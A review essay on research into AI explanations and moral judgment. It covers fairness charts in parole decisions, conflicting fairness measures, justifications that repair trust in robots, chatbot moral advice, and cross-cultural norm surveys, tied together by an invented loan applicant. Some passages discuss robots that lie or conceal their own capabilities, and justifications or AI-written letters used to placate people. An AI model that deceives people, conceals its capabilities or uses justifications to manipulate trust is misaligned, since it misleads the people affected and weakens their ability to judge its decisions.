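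A bank can't find the best explanation by asking people which one they prefer. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) compared six types of explanation in everyday situations, including a bank's refusal to lend to a 67-year-old retiree. The types people valued depended on who they were and what the decision was about. These preferences also don't show whether an explanation would help anyone find a mistake.

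### Parole decisions with a warning about bias

An explanation can also show how the model treats whole groups. An officer who knew the bank's model was harsher on immigrants might take more care over Nadia's case. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of explanation on 48 Americans, half Black and half white, who decided whether to grant parole.

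The researchers started from the COMPAS records of American defendants and created versions of each criminal history for Black and white men and women, so that every group had the same rate of reoffending. Each volunteer decided 8 cases alone, 16 with a recommendation from an AI, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart showing how strongly the AI favoured one ethnic group and which inputs contributed to the bias. The order of the three conditions varied.

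The AI and its bias were fictitious. The researchers made half the recommendations correct and generated the charts from random numbers. Half the recommendations came with a chart showing high bias and half with one showing low bias, regardless of whether the recommendation was correct. The experiment can therefore show how people behave when they see a chart that presents an AI as biased, but not whether a chart helps them find real bias.

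Daish and colleagues measured fairness by comparing each volunteer's decisions about different groups. For example, a volunteer who was right about 75% of white candidates and 50% of Black candidates had an accuracy gap of 25 percentage points. They then averaged the ethnicity gaps across volunteers.

| Gap in | Alone (8 cases) | With AI advice (16) | With advice and bias chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
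| Accuracy | 27 | 17 | 11 |
| Share denied parole | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Share of non-reoffenders denied | 40 | 20 | 17 |
| Share of reoffenders released | 34 | 26 | 20 |
| Share of denials that were correct | 35 | 28 | 21 |

The differences across the three conditions were statistically significant for the first three measures but not for the last two. For gaps between men and women, the differences were significant for four of the five measures. The exception was the share of denials that were correct, which the bias chart displayed.

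Chance alone could produce these falls. Someone who judges four Black and four white candidates will usually do better on one group than the other by luck, and this gap tends to shrink over more cases. An unbiased volunteer who was right 60% of the time, as these volunteers were, would show an average accuracy gap of about 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The reported gaps are no larger. Daish and colleagues say they simulated this problem beforehand and found the extra variability non-significant, but they don't give the figures.

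The accuracy gap between men and women fell just as much, from 24 points to 17 and then 11, even though the charts contained no information about sex. This too is what one would expect if the number of cases caused the drop.

The paper is also inconsistent about its main comparison. According to the abstract, the charts "marginally" improved fairness over AI advice alone, but according to the conclusion, decisions with charts were "significantly" fairer than those with unexplained advice. The paper reports no test that directly compares fairness in those two conditions, so the evidence doesn't support "significantly".

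Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all conditions, but the average share of denials that were correct rose from 45% when volunteers decided alone to 53% with advice and 63% with charts. The 45% is odd because half the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who is right more than half the time overall must also be right about more than half of the people they deny. Volunteers who denied parole to hardly anyone in their eight cases may have distorted the average.

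The charts had no significant effect on automation bias, which the researchers measured as agreement with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Agreement was 59% without charts and 57% with them (p = .305). Volunteers rated the system less usable with charts, giving it 65 on a standard 100-point scale, compared with 73 for AI advice without charts and 76 when they worked alone. When asked about the charts, they identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

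### Two measures of the same decisions

A chart like this has to use a measure of unfairness, and different measures can give opposite results. Suppose a parole board considers 20 people from each of two groups, and 8 people in group A and 4 in group B would reoffend if released.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 8 | 4 |
| Would not reoffend | 12 | 16 |
| Denied parole, would reoffend | 6 | 3 |
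| Denied parole, would not reoffend | 2 | 1 |

The share of denials that were correct is 75% in both groups (6 out of 8 in group A and 3 out of 4 in group B), so a chart of this measure would show no bias. The share of harmless people whom the board denied parole is 17% in group A (2 out of 12) and 6% in group B (1 out of 16). A chart of the second measure would show that harmless people in group A were nearly three times as likely to stay in prison.

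The board can't easily fix this. If it released one of the two harmless people it had denied in group A, the second measure would improve to 8% versus 6%. But 86% of its denials in group A (6 of 7) would then be correct, compared with 75% in group B, so the first chart would show bias against group B.

The conflict follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group who would reoffend, *c* the share of denials that are correct, and *t* the share of reoffenders whom the board denies. Correct denials then make up *p* × *t* of the group, and each comes with (1 − *c*)/*c* incorrect ones. Dividing by the share who wouldn't reoffend gives

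share of harmless people denied = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *c*) / *c*] × *t*

In the example, *c* and *t* are 75% in both groups, but *p* is 40% in group A and 20% in group B, so the result must differ. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a board can equalise all three measures only if it never denies parole to a harmless person or never denies it to anyone who would reoffend.

Daish and colleagues removed the conflict by giving every group the same rate of reoffending, but in real records the rates usually differ. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, cite COMPAS figures in which 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested. These figures may partly reflect where the police make arrests, so a difference in rearrest rates isn't necessarily a difference in behaviour. When groups reoffend at different rates,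 measures such as accuracy and error rates will generally differ between them even if everyone faces the same standard. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Tong and colleagues studied how people judge fairness when they learn that groups differ. They described a system for detecting cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B", and asked volunteers to rate the fairness of three versions. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. The combined system could be 88% accurate for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for one and 78% for the other.

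When the volunteers didn't know of any difference between the separate models, they preferred equal accuracy. When they saw a 10-point difference, they gave the highest average rating to the version that preserved it. They rated this version significantly fairer than the one that gave both races the average accuracy. They also tended to rate it above the version that raised both races to the higher figure, 88%, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. This preference is strange because raising both to 88% would improve accuracy for Race B without reducing it for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the separate models' results as a baseline and judged fairness by departures from it.

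The volunteers also considered why the gap might have arisen. They no longer clearly preferred to preserve it when the race with better results also had more training data, presumably because poor data collection might have caused the gap. They were more willing to accept it when that race had better results despite having less data.

Only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey finished it and passed the checks, and most of those 85 had some technical background. The study varied what people knew about the groups, and didn't compare charts of different fairness measures. But it does show that people can change their minds about whether the same outcome is fair when they see another figure to compare it with. An officer who saw that the bank's refusals were equally accurate for immigrants and everyone else might call the model fair, then change her mind if she saw how many reliable immigrants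 it turned away.

An explanation of a single case can also affect whether a decision looks unfair. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had people use AI advice to guess from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. The explanations highlighted words that had influenced the AI, but they didn't help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. When the highlighted words were about gender, people overrode recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. When the words looked relevant to the job, people accepted more of the wrong recommendations that fitted these stereotypes.

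Nadia's transfers abroad look relevant to her finances. If the attribution showed that her nationality had raised her estimated risk by 3 percentage points, most officers would probably object. Few would object to the same 3 points for the transfers, even if the model used them mainly as a sign of her nationality.

### Where the right answer comes from

In all of these experiments on wrong advice, the researchers choose which answer counts as right. This gives them an advantage over the bank, which never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. They can create errors of a known size and count exactly how many people follow the wrong advice. They can also decide at random who sees an explanation, so they can separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the kind of person who reads one.

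Hunsicker and colleagues asked their six graduate students to assess twelve applicants, then kept the six applicants whose ratings were closest to average and on whom the students agreed most. This was sensible, because a score can only be called 40 points too low if there is a correct score to compare it with. But it limits what the results mean, because it removed the applicants about whom reasonable people differed.

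In the parole experiment, the right decision was to deny parole to everyone who went on to reoffend and grant it to everyone else. A real parole board, like the bank, has only an estimate of risk, so it can decide properly and still be wrong about the person. In the loan data that Cau and Spano used, the right answer was the lender's own decision, so a volunteer who saw that the lender had been unfair, and decided differently, would have counted as mistaken.

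Such experiments therefore test whether people can spot inaccurate outputs or departures from a standard the researchers have already chosen. They can't show whether an explanation helps people judge the standard itself. Testing that would require experiments on cases with no agreed right answer.

The AI also made errors much more often than an officer would normally see. It was wrong in half the cases about cars and parole, and in about a quarter of those about students. A bank would be unlikely to keep a model that bad. An officer whose model is nearly always right gets little practice at disagreeing with it, and she may be less alert than these volunteers when it makes a mistake about Nadia.

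## Experiments on morally disputed decisions

When there is no agreed right answer, researchers can't count how often people catch a system's mistakes, but they can measure whether a stated reason changes people's verdict on an act, how strongly they disapprove of it, or whether they trust the machine afterwards. Many of these experiments use moral dilemmas, in which some people will object whatever the machine does.

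### Robots that justify themselves

Norms often conflict, so a robot that obeys one may have to break another, and some people around it will disapprove. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* (Phillips and Malle, 2025) tested what such a robot could say to regain their trust. It compared explanations, which give only the reason the robot acted, with justifications, which also name the norms and values that the action upheld.

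In an invented example, a care-home robot promises a resident not to tell her daughter about her falls, but tells the daughter anyway. The robot might explain its decision by saying, "I told your daughter because you fell again this morning." To justify the decision, it might add, "I should keep my promises, but protecting you from a serious injury matters more."

In three experiments with 3,596 participants in total, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations did, even when participants disagreed with the robot's choice. Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the particular act but still appreciate its general ability to make trustworthy decisions.

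Phillips and Malle replicated the result, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but the participants could have had good or bad reasons for their trust. Their reasons may have been good, because the resident in the care home learns from the justification that the robot is designed to treat promises as binding but safety as more important. She may still think it should have kept quiet, but she can now expect it to keep a harmless secret. That is a sensible reason to trust it more than a robot that shows no sign of having considered the promise. People often trust a colleague in the same way after a decision they would have made differently.

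But the participants may just have liked the wording. A manufacturer could program the robot to give an explanation like this after every broken promise. If the robot had kept the secret and the resident then broke her hip, it could have told the daughter that respecting her mother's wishes mattered more than preventing a fall. If either explanation would have restored trust, the trust has little to do with how well the robot weighs promises against safety.

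Nadia's bank could write to her: "We know that supporting your parents is an important duty, but we have to put the safety of our depositors' money first." This would show her where she and the bank disagree, which the feature attribution doesn't. It might also make her less likely to complain. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu concede that decision makers can use justifications merely to placate people, and a bank with that aim would want her disapproval to fall. Phillips and Malle regard this fall in disapproval as useful because it may help robots take on social roles that involve moral decisions. But it helps someone judge a decision only if she disapproved too strongly to begin with.

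### The same advice with and without reasons

If reasons help people judge an act, removing them should change some verdicts. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, using the "bridge" version of the trolley dilemma. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. Utilitarians, who want the greatest good for the greatest number, would tend to push. Followers of Kant object to using a person as a mere means. Most people think pushing is wrong.

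Participants read an answer that ChatGPT had given in December 2022 on whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and then gave their own verdict. ChatGPT had recommended the sacrifice in some answers and opposed it in others, so the researchers used one of each. Both answers contained one sentence of clear advice and several sentences of argument. Some participants saw the whole answer, and others saw it without the argument. Some were told that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral advisor. The analysis covers 1,269 participants who correctly identified both the advice and its stated source afterwards.

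The table gives the share of each group who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Source of the advice | Advice | With argument | Without argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor | Don't push | 18% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Don't push | 27% | 23% |

The advice had a large effect on people's judgments, but the researchers detected no effect from adding an argument. When the advice came with an argument, people advised to push were 50 percentage points more likely to favour pushing than people advised not to, averaged over the two sources. Without an argument, the gap was 56.5 points. Allowing for sampling error, arguments could have widened the gap by at most about 3 points.

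Participants did find ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it came with an argument, rating it an average of 3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.29 without one. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma will follow any advice that gets them out of it, then persuade themselves that the advice was sound.

Their other evidence for this is weaker. Among people who followed the advice, those who believed it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than those who believed it came from a moral advisor. When the advice included an argument, the average ratings were 4.31 and 3.79, although the wording was identical. The researchers infer that people made up for ChatGPT's lack of moral authority by overrating its advice. But some people may follow a moral advisor out of respect and follow a chatbot only if its advice seems convincing. The chatbot's followers would then include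 fewer doubters. Among all participants, the difference was only about 0.2 points. *Justification optional*, the published version, suggests more cautiously that advice "might" offer an easy escape from a dilemma.

People may also not notice that advice has influenced them. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found that participants underestimated ChatGPT's influence on them. The science news service Scimex reports in *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* that 80% of participants said the advice had not affected their answers. A bank therefore couldn't rely on just asking its loan officers whether a justification had swayed them.

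### Deferring to advice or weighing it

People can change their minds because they trust an adviser or because they find the adviser's reasons convincing. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) illustrates the difference with a friend who tells you not to buy an expensive mountain bike. You might ignore the friend's opinion of bikes but change your mind when reminded that you only want to ride five flat miles to work. You can check that reason yourself, even if you don't trust the person who gives it. Many philosophers think the difference matters especially in ethics, because someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a priest or professor said so hasn't understood why it might be wrong.

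Landes and colleagues used everyday dilemmas instead of the trolley problem. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that a stranger would pay $300. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote four sentences in favour of keeping the promise and four in favour of taking the extra money. Participants marked what the seller should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to generous.

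In the first study, 189 people considered six dilemmas. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Believing that the advice came from ChatGPT rather than from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy" made no significant difference to their answers, though they rated the philosopher as more reliable. Their reliability ratings depended much more on what the adviser recommended. On a 100-point scale, advisers who recommended the generous option scored 73 and those who recommended the selfish one scored 35. Many participants evidently judged the adviser by whether they liked the advice, but the selfish advice still influenced their answers.

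The second study let 490 people judge the adviser's quality by asking it their own questions. The adviser, called "AdviceAI", was GPT-4o instructed to be either helpful or useless. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants then saw advice on a dilemma they had already answered, and could answer it again.

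The advice moved people by an average of 18.5 points, and whether AdviceAI had been helpful or useless before made no detectable difference. Selfish advice moved people by 22 points, compared with 15 for generous advice. These shifts may not be typical, because the researchers chose two dilemmas in which the same advice had already moved people in the first study.

In the third study, good reasons made a recommendation no more persuasive than no reasons. This counts against the idea, which the previous result might suggest, that participants were weighing the reasons and not relying on the adviser's reputation. Patently absurd reasons, however, may have made a recommendation less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer each time they receive advice, using a rule of thumb such as "this advice seems good enough".

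People could also have supplied the reasons themselves. They already know why one might keep a promise to an uncle, or why five deaths are worse than one. A bare recommendation may be enough to bring these arguments to mind, in which case a written justification would add little. If so, justifications should make more difference when the norm is unfamiliar. An officer who has never sent money to her parents might learn something from reading why Nadia's community regards it as a sign of reliability.

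In four more studies, reported in a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff also found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers. People were more open to advice that fitted their own norms and that they found useful. So an officer who already puts prudence first will probably find the bank's justification persuasive, but Nadia probably won't.

### Reasons that people reject

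Several experiments show that the content of a justification sometimes affects trust. One, by Vonasch and co-authors, concerned a robot that offered people a cookie and $2. People tend to suspect hidden drawbacks in an offer like this. The robot said it was making the offer because it had been eating cookies with friends, which participants found implausible for a robot, though not for a human. The implausible reason made them suspect more hidden drawbacks, trust the robot less and accept the offer less often.

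In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked people about several kinds of robot deception, including lying about the world, perhaps to spare someone's feelings, and concealing one of the robot's own capabilities. Participants offered the fewest justifications for concealed capabilities, and were most likely to extend responsibility for them to someone other than the robot. The researchers infer that only a very powerful competing norm could outweigh people's strong disapproval of this concealment.

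*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* suggests that it matters little which value a robot appeals to. In the study, a robot explained morally ambiguous behaviour as good, logical, normal, in its own interest or in the interest of others. Participants who watched it on video judged its morality and trustworthiness much the same whichever reason it gave. The reason had only small effects on participants who met the robot in person. For example, they held it less responsible for some behaviour when it appealed to what was normal. This fits poorly with Phillips and Malle's result, unless a justification has to name the particular norms in conflict and not just call an act good.

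Together, these experiments suggest that people reject reasons that are obviously absurd or don't fit the speaker. The bank's sentence about depositors' money would easily meet this low standard, and so would a sentence in defense of the opposite policy.

A better test would measure whether justifications help people tell a good decision maker from a bad one. Researchers could program one robot to rank safety above promises in every case and another to choose at random, then cite whichever norm supported its choice. Participants would read several justifications from each robot and predict what that robot would do next. If they trusted the consistent robot more and predicted its choices better, they would have learned something about how it decides from its justifications. They would still have to judge whether safety ought to come before promises.

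### Trust in competence and trust in morals

People can lose trust in a system's competence and trust in its morals separately. The care-home resident, for example, might trust the robot to detect a fall but not to respect her wishes. In a laboratory study, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf (*Would You Trust Me Now?*) found that a robot's breaches of integrity reduced moral trust more, while failures of competence affected trust in its performance. After either kind of failure, denying the problem made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did.

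An explanation may restore one kind of trust but not another. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had people carry out a simulated military mission with a robot or virtual human partner that led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner told some participants that it had failed to detect the threat, and told others that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk.

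The researchers measured perceptions of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, the three parts of trustworthiness in the model that Visser and colleagues summarise. Admitting an error repaired all three, while explaining the choice repaired only perceived ability. These effects were the same for robot and human partners.

The partner that put the mission first came close to justifying its decision, since it named what it had valued more than safety. Yet it didn't regain moral trust, which seems to conflict with Phillips and Malle's finding. This may be because the partner had endangered the participants themselves, or because justifications mostly restore confidence in an agent's ability to make decisions. The second reason would fit Phillips and Malle's conclusion that people appreciate the robot's "general competence" even while they blame it for what it did.

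Nadia is in a similar position to the people on the mission, because the bank's priorities work against her. The bank's letter might convince her that the bank assesses risk carefully but not that it cares about people like her. The same letter might completely satisfy the loan officer, because she loses nothing when Nadia is refused.

Experiments can also describe an explanation in moral terms but measure only trust in competence. Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, asked 160 people to estimate the calories in pictures of food, with help from an AI agent. For each picture, they chose whether to rely on the agent or on themselves. The agent's explanations emphasised one of three principles:

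- honesty about its capabilities and confidence
- transparency about how it reached its estimate
- fairness, in the sense of disclosing risks such as bias in its data or algorithm.

Participants who saw the fairness explanations achieved appropriate trust most often. Honesty explanations were better at building and restoring people's reported trust.

But "appropriate" here meant that people's beliefs about the agent matched how well it performed the task. A warning about biased data could help with that by showing when an estimate was likely to be wrong. If the agent had seen few pictures of Ethiopian food, a user would have good reason to make her own estimate of an Ethiopian meal. Participants did not have to decide whether the agent had treated anyone unfairly, so the result is good evidence for disclosing bias, but not that disclosure helps people judge a disputed moral decision.

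An experiment with Delphi, an AI system trained to answer moral questions, came closer to testing moral trust. Researchers asked people to question Delphi and judge whether it was morally competent and trustworthy. Some talked to it through a humanlike robot and others through a web page. Both groups rated it highly on each, but they faulted it for not justifying its answers and were hesitant to rely on such systems in future.

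Their complaint was reasonable, because a verdict without reasons gives a user nothing to examine or dispute. But justifications might not have improved their judgment. The people who read ChatGPT's advice about the trolley also rated it more highly when it came with an argument, although their own verdicts were much the same with or without one.

The main experiments measured the following.

| Experiment | What participants judged | Kind of trust |
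|---|---|---|
| Phillips and Malle | The robot's act and its trustworthiness | Trust in its competence to make moral decisions, as they interpret it |
| Krügel and colleagues | The dilemma, the advice and the adviser's moral authority | Moral |
| Landes and colleagues | The dilemmas and the adviser's quality, trustworthiness and reliability | Mostly moral |
| Kox and colleagues | The partner's ability, benevolence and integrity | Both, separately |
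| Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) | Whether to rely on the agent or themselves | Competence |
| Delphi experiment | The system's moral competence, morality and trustworthiness | Mostly moral |

People sometimes draw the distinction themselves. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, quotes a participant who found the system "useful for intel" but didn't particularly trust its advice. Another wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant advised by the robot described following it blindly. These accounts may understate the system's influence, since many people who read ChatGPT's advice wrongly thought it hadn't affected them.

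In other settings, *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine preregistered studies whose 3,895 participants inferred from a machine's intelligence that it was morally competent and even morally motivated. That inference is risky, because a system can predict loan defaults accurately and still be built to serve a bad policy.

This is even riskier when the justification itself is the evidence of intelligence. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people guessed whether a human or a language model had written a justification, and were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. A bank could have a model write Nadia a thoughtful letter about family duty and prudence, and she might take it as a sign that someone at the bank had thought about her situation.

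## Surveys and comparisons across cultures

Nadia's dispute with the bank is invented, as is the gap between her community's norms and the loan officer's. Surveys can show how much real societies differ in what people approve of, but not whether people are right to approve of it. Two very large surveys seem to conflict. In one, people in 90 societies mostly agreed about everyday behaviour, while in the other, countries fell into three groups with different views on whom a driverless car should save.

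### Everyday behaviour in 90 societies

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people on how appropriate certain behaviours are in certain situations. The survey combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing, crying, kissing and using a mobile phone, with ten situations, including a funeral, a library, a bus and a job interview. Each person rated a random selection of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", and the researchers treated the average rating in a society as its norm.

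Societies largely agreed on which combinations were more appropriate than others. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that ratings varied much more between behaviours within one society than between societies for the same behaviour. This surprised the researchers, because discussions of social norms tend to focus on cultural differences.

The researchers also asked what the main problem would be for someone who disapproved of each combination. People could answer that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. The researchers then calculated the share of the variation in each concern that the behaviour alone could not explain. A concern that depended only on the behaviour would score 0%.

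| Concern | Example | Share that depends on the situation | Correlation between more and less individualistic societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulgarity | Kissing in a job interview | 9% | 0.96 |
| Inconsiderateness | Laughing out loud in a library | 60% | 0.92 |
| Lack of sense | Reading a newspaper at the movies | 79% | 0.88 |

The correlations show that people in very different societies object to the same things for much the same reasons, but the percentages matter more for explanations. Suppose an AI system in a public building reports a visitor for laughing loudly. A guard who sees only the words "loud laughter" can't tell whether the report was appropriate, because the visitor may have been in the reading room or at a party in the hall. A guard from almost any of the 90 societies would need to know where the visitor was.

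### The same order but different strictness

Societies differed more in how strict they were. Eriksson and colleagues linked this to what they call individualistic morality, which they measured with nine dilemmas. In one, participants chose whether it is right to cause pain to someone or to be disloyal to one's kin, if there is no other choice. Average scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Societies with higher scores put protecting individuals ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. They were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. The coefficient for overall permissiveness, 0.28, implies that the average rating would be about 0.9 points higher in Sweden than in Ethiopia.

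A difference of that size can change whether a behavior counts as appropriate, even when two societies rank behaviors in the same order. Suppose people in one society rate talking on a bus 4.9, eating on it 4.0 and shouting on it 2.2, and people in another rate each 0.9 points lower. The two sets of ratings correlate perfectly. But the scale's midpoint is 3.5, so eating on the bus is appropriate in the first society and inappropriate in the second, where it scores 3.1. Anyone who applies a single cut-off in many countries, as online platforms often do to users' posts, will run into this problem.

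Norms also changed little over twenty years. Michele Gelfand and colleagues had asked about 12 of the behaviours in the same ten situations between 2000 and 2003, and Eriksson and colleagues compared the answers from 22 societies. Norms had become more permissive by an average of only 0.03 points, but ratings for some behaviours changed more. Ratings for crying rose by 0.56 points, with increases in all 22 societies, while ratings for flirting fell by 0.34 and for arguing by 0.31.

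The researchers had expected people to become more tolerant of vulgar behaviour, but found the opposite. They give flirting and cursing as examples, although their table shows that the average rating for cursing rose slightly, by 0.09.

At least 55% of the participants were students, and the average age was 27. The researchers recruited whomever they could reach in each society, so the samples may not represent whole populations, though students and non-students scored much the same on the morality scale. An average of 54 people rated each combination in each society, but some combinations had only one rater. About 15,600 participants passed the attention checks, and excluding those who failed made little difference to the main results.

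A bigger limitation is that the survey covered everyday behaviour and no decisions by AI systems. Eriksson and colleagues also left out concerns such as loyalty and authority, which they expect to matter in hierarchies and in relations between groups. Nadia's transfers are a matter of loyalty to her parents, and the bank has authority over her application. The survey is therefore least informative about whether people agree on cases like hers.

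### The Moral Machine

The best-known survey of norms for AI systems is older and concerned a different kind of question. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), website visitors from 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million decisions about accidents involving driverless cars.

In one scenario, a car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy inside. Visitors had to choose one outcome. The scenarios varied nine factors, including how many people would die, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

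Because several factors varied at once, the researchers used a statistical method to separate their effects. For each factor, they calculated how much more often visitors spared one kind of character than the other. Visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, or in about three-quarters of such choices. The three strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

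The researchers then grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. People in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for saving the young. In the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France, this preference was stronger, and people were less inclined to favour humans over pets. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

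Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was self-selected and probably resembles the tech-savvy people most interested in driverless cars. They also warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what a society wants.

### Letting people choose equality

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore someone's age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Half the participants had to choose which of two groups a car should kill, while the other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

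When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. Most people also chose equal treatment over saving the young, the fit or those with higher status. In another study, 89.9% of American participants preferred a car that based its decisions only on factors such as the number of lives at stake to one that also used personal features.

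In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad's team answered that the wording had helped produce this result. They noted that the first two options used the word "kill", while the third mentioned only equal treatment. The third option could just as accurately have read that the car should "indiscriminately kill" children and elderly people. When Bigman and Gray used a less attractive wording in another study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It remained very high for some of them, at 92.6% for ignoring gender.

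The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who used sliders to show how much each factor should count. Setting a slider to the middle meant that the car should ignore that factor. Most visitors still favoured the young, but the most common setting on the gender slider was the middle. Social status was the one clear surprise, because people had tended to save high-status characters in the scenarios but wanted equal treatment when they set the slider.

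The sliders weren't neutral, though, because each started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices. Someone who had saved more children began with the slider already set towards saving the young, and anchoring may have kept it there. The researchers found much the same pattern when they looked only at sliders that people had moved, but a person can move a slider and still stop short of the middle.

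A bank could get equally different answers from its customers, depending on the question. If it asked whether to lend its last €10,000 to someone who sends money to relatives abroad or to someone with the same income who doesn't, many would pick the second. Many of the same customers could also say yes if the bank asked whether it should ignore what people send to their families. If the bank then told Nadia that its policy reflected public opinion, she would need to see the question to judge the claim. Bigman and Gray's samples also came from two Western countries, so they don't show whether support for equal treatment varies between cultures.

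### Why one survey found agreement and the other difference

Part of the contrast comes from how Awad and colleagues presented their results. To form the clusters, they standardised each country's preferences, measuring how far each figure lies from the average in units of the typical spread. Suppose the advantage for young characters is 45, 49 and 53 points in three countries. The standardised scores are −1, 0 and 1, but they would be the same if the advantages were 9, 49 and 89 points. A chart of standardised scores therefore shows which countries are above or below average, but not how many points apart they are.

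The Moral Machine data also contain a good deal of agreement. The clusters differed mainly in how strongly people held each preference. People in nearly all countries favoured women, for example, but to different degrees. Dividing visitors worldwide by age, education, sex, income, politics or religion never reversed any of the nine preferences. Awad and colleagues thought there was enough agreement to make shared rules possible. Conversely, Eriksson and colleagues could have grouped their 90 societies by strictness and drawn a map of differences.

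The questions also differed. Deciding whom a car should kill requires ranking one value above another, while rating laughter in a library does not. People can agree that age deserves respect and that children have more of their lives ahead of them, and still disagree about whom to save. Eriksson and colleagues measured morality with dilemmas that forced this kind of choice, and societies varied considerably on those too. This fits David Wong's view that people can share basic values and rank them differently.

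The comparison doesn't prove that forced choices cause the disagreement, because the two surveys also covered different topics and different people. A better test would ask the same people in several countries both to rate single acts and to choose between them. For Nadia's case, researchers could first ask how appropriate it is to support one's parents and how appropriate it is for a bank to be cautious, and then ask which should take priority when the two conflict. People might well agree on much of the first part and disagree on the second, but these surveys didn't ask such questions.

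### Who takes part in studies of explanations

Even if societies agreed about a decision, they might want different explanations of it. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviews 206 studies, published between 2012 and mid-2022, in which people evaluated AI explanations. In 193 of them, the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect the results.

Nearly half the papers, 99, didn't report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 tested only people from "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. Peters and Carman also checked whether the papers drew conclusions about users or people in general.

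| Participants | Papers | Papers with a general conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 87 | 63 |
| Only non-WEIRD | 9 | 5 |
| Mixed | 11 | 7 |

Researchers with only Western participants generalised about as often as those with more varied samples. A single sentence such as "users prefer short explanations" was enough to count as generalising. Peters and Carman accept that a finding from one population can hold elsewhere, so some of these generalisations may be true, but the researchers rarely gave a reason to think so.

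Of 34 literature reviews of such studies, 28 didn't mention that culture might affect what people need from an explanation, and 32 didn't comment on the narrow samples. Some of the experiments on spotting wrong decisions also used narrow samples. The parole study by Daish and colleagues, for instance, tested only Americans, so it can't show how people elsewhere would respond to a chart of racial bias.

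### Explaining by roles and circumstances

Peters and Carman think the omission matters because earlier research found cultural differences in how people explain each other's behaviour. In studies from the 1980s and 1990s, participants in individualist countries such as the United States tended to cite a person's character, beliefs or attitudes. Participants in India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often cited social norms, roles or circumstances. If a nurse helps a patient, an observer might say that she is kind or that looking after patients is her job. If a man robs a bank, an observer might blame his greed or his poverty.

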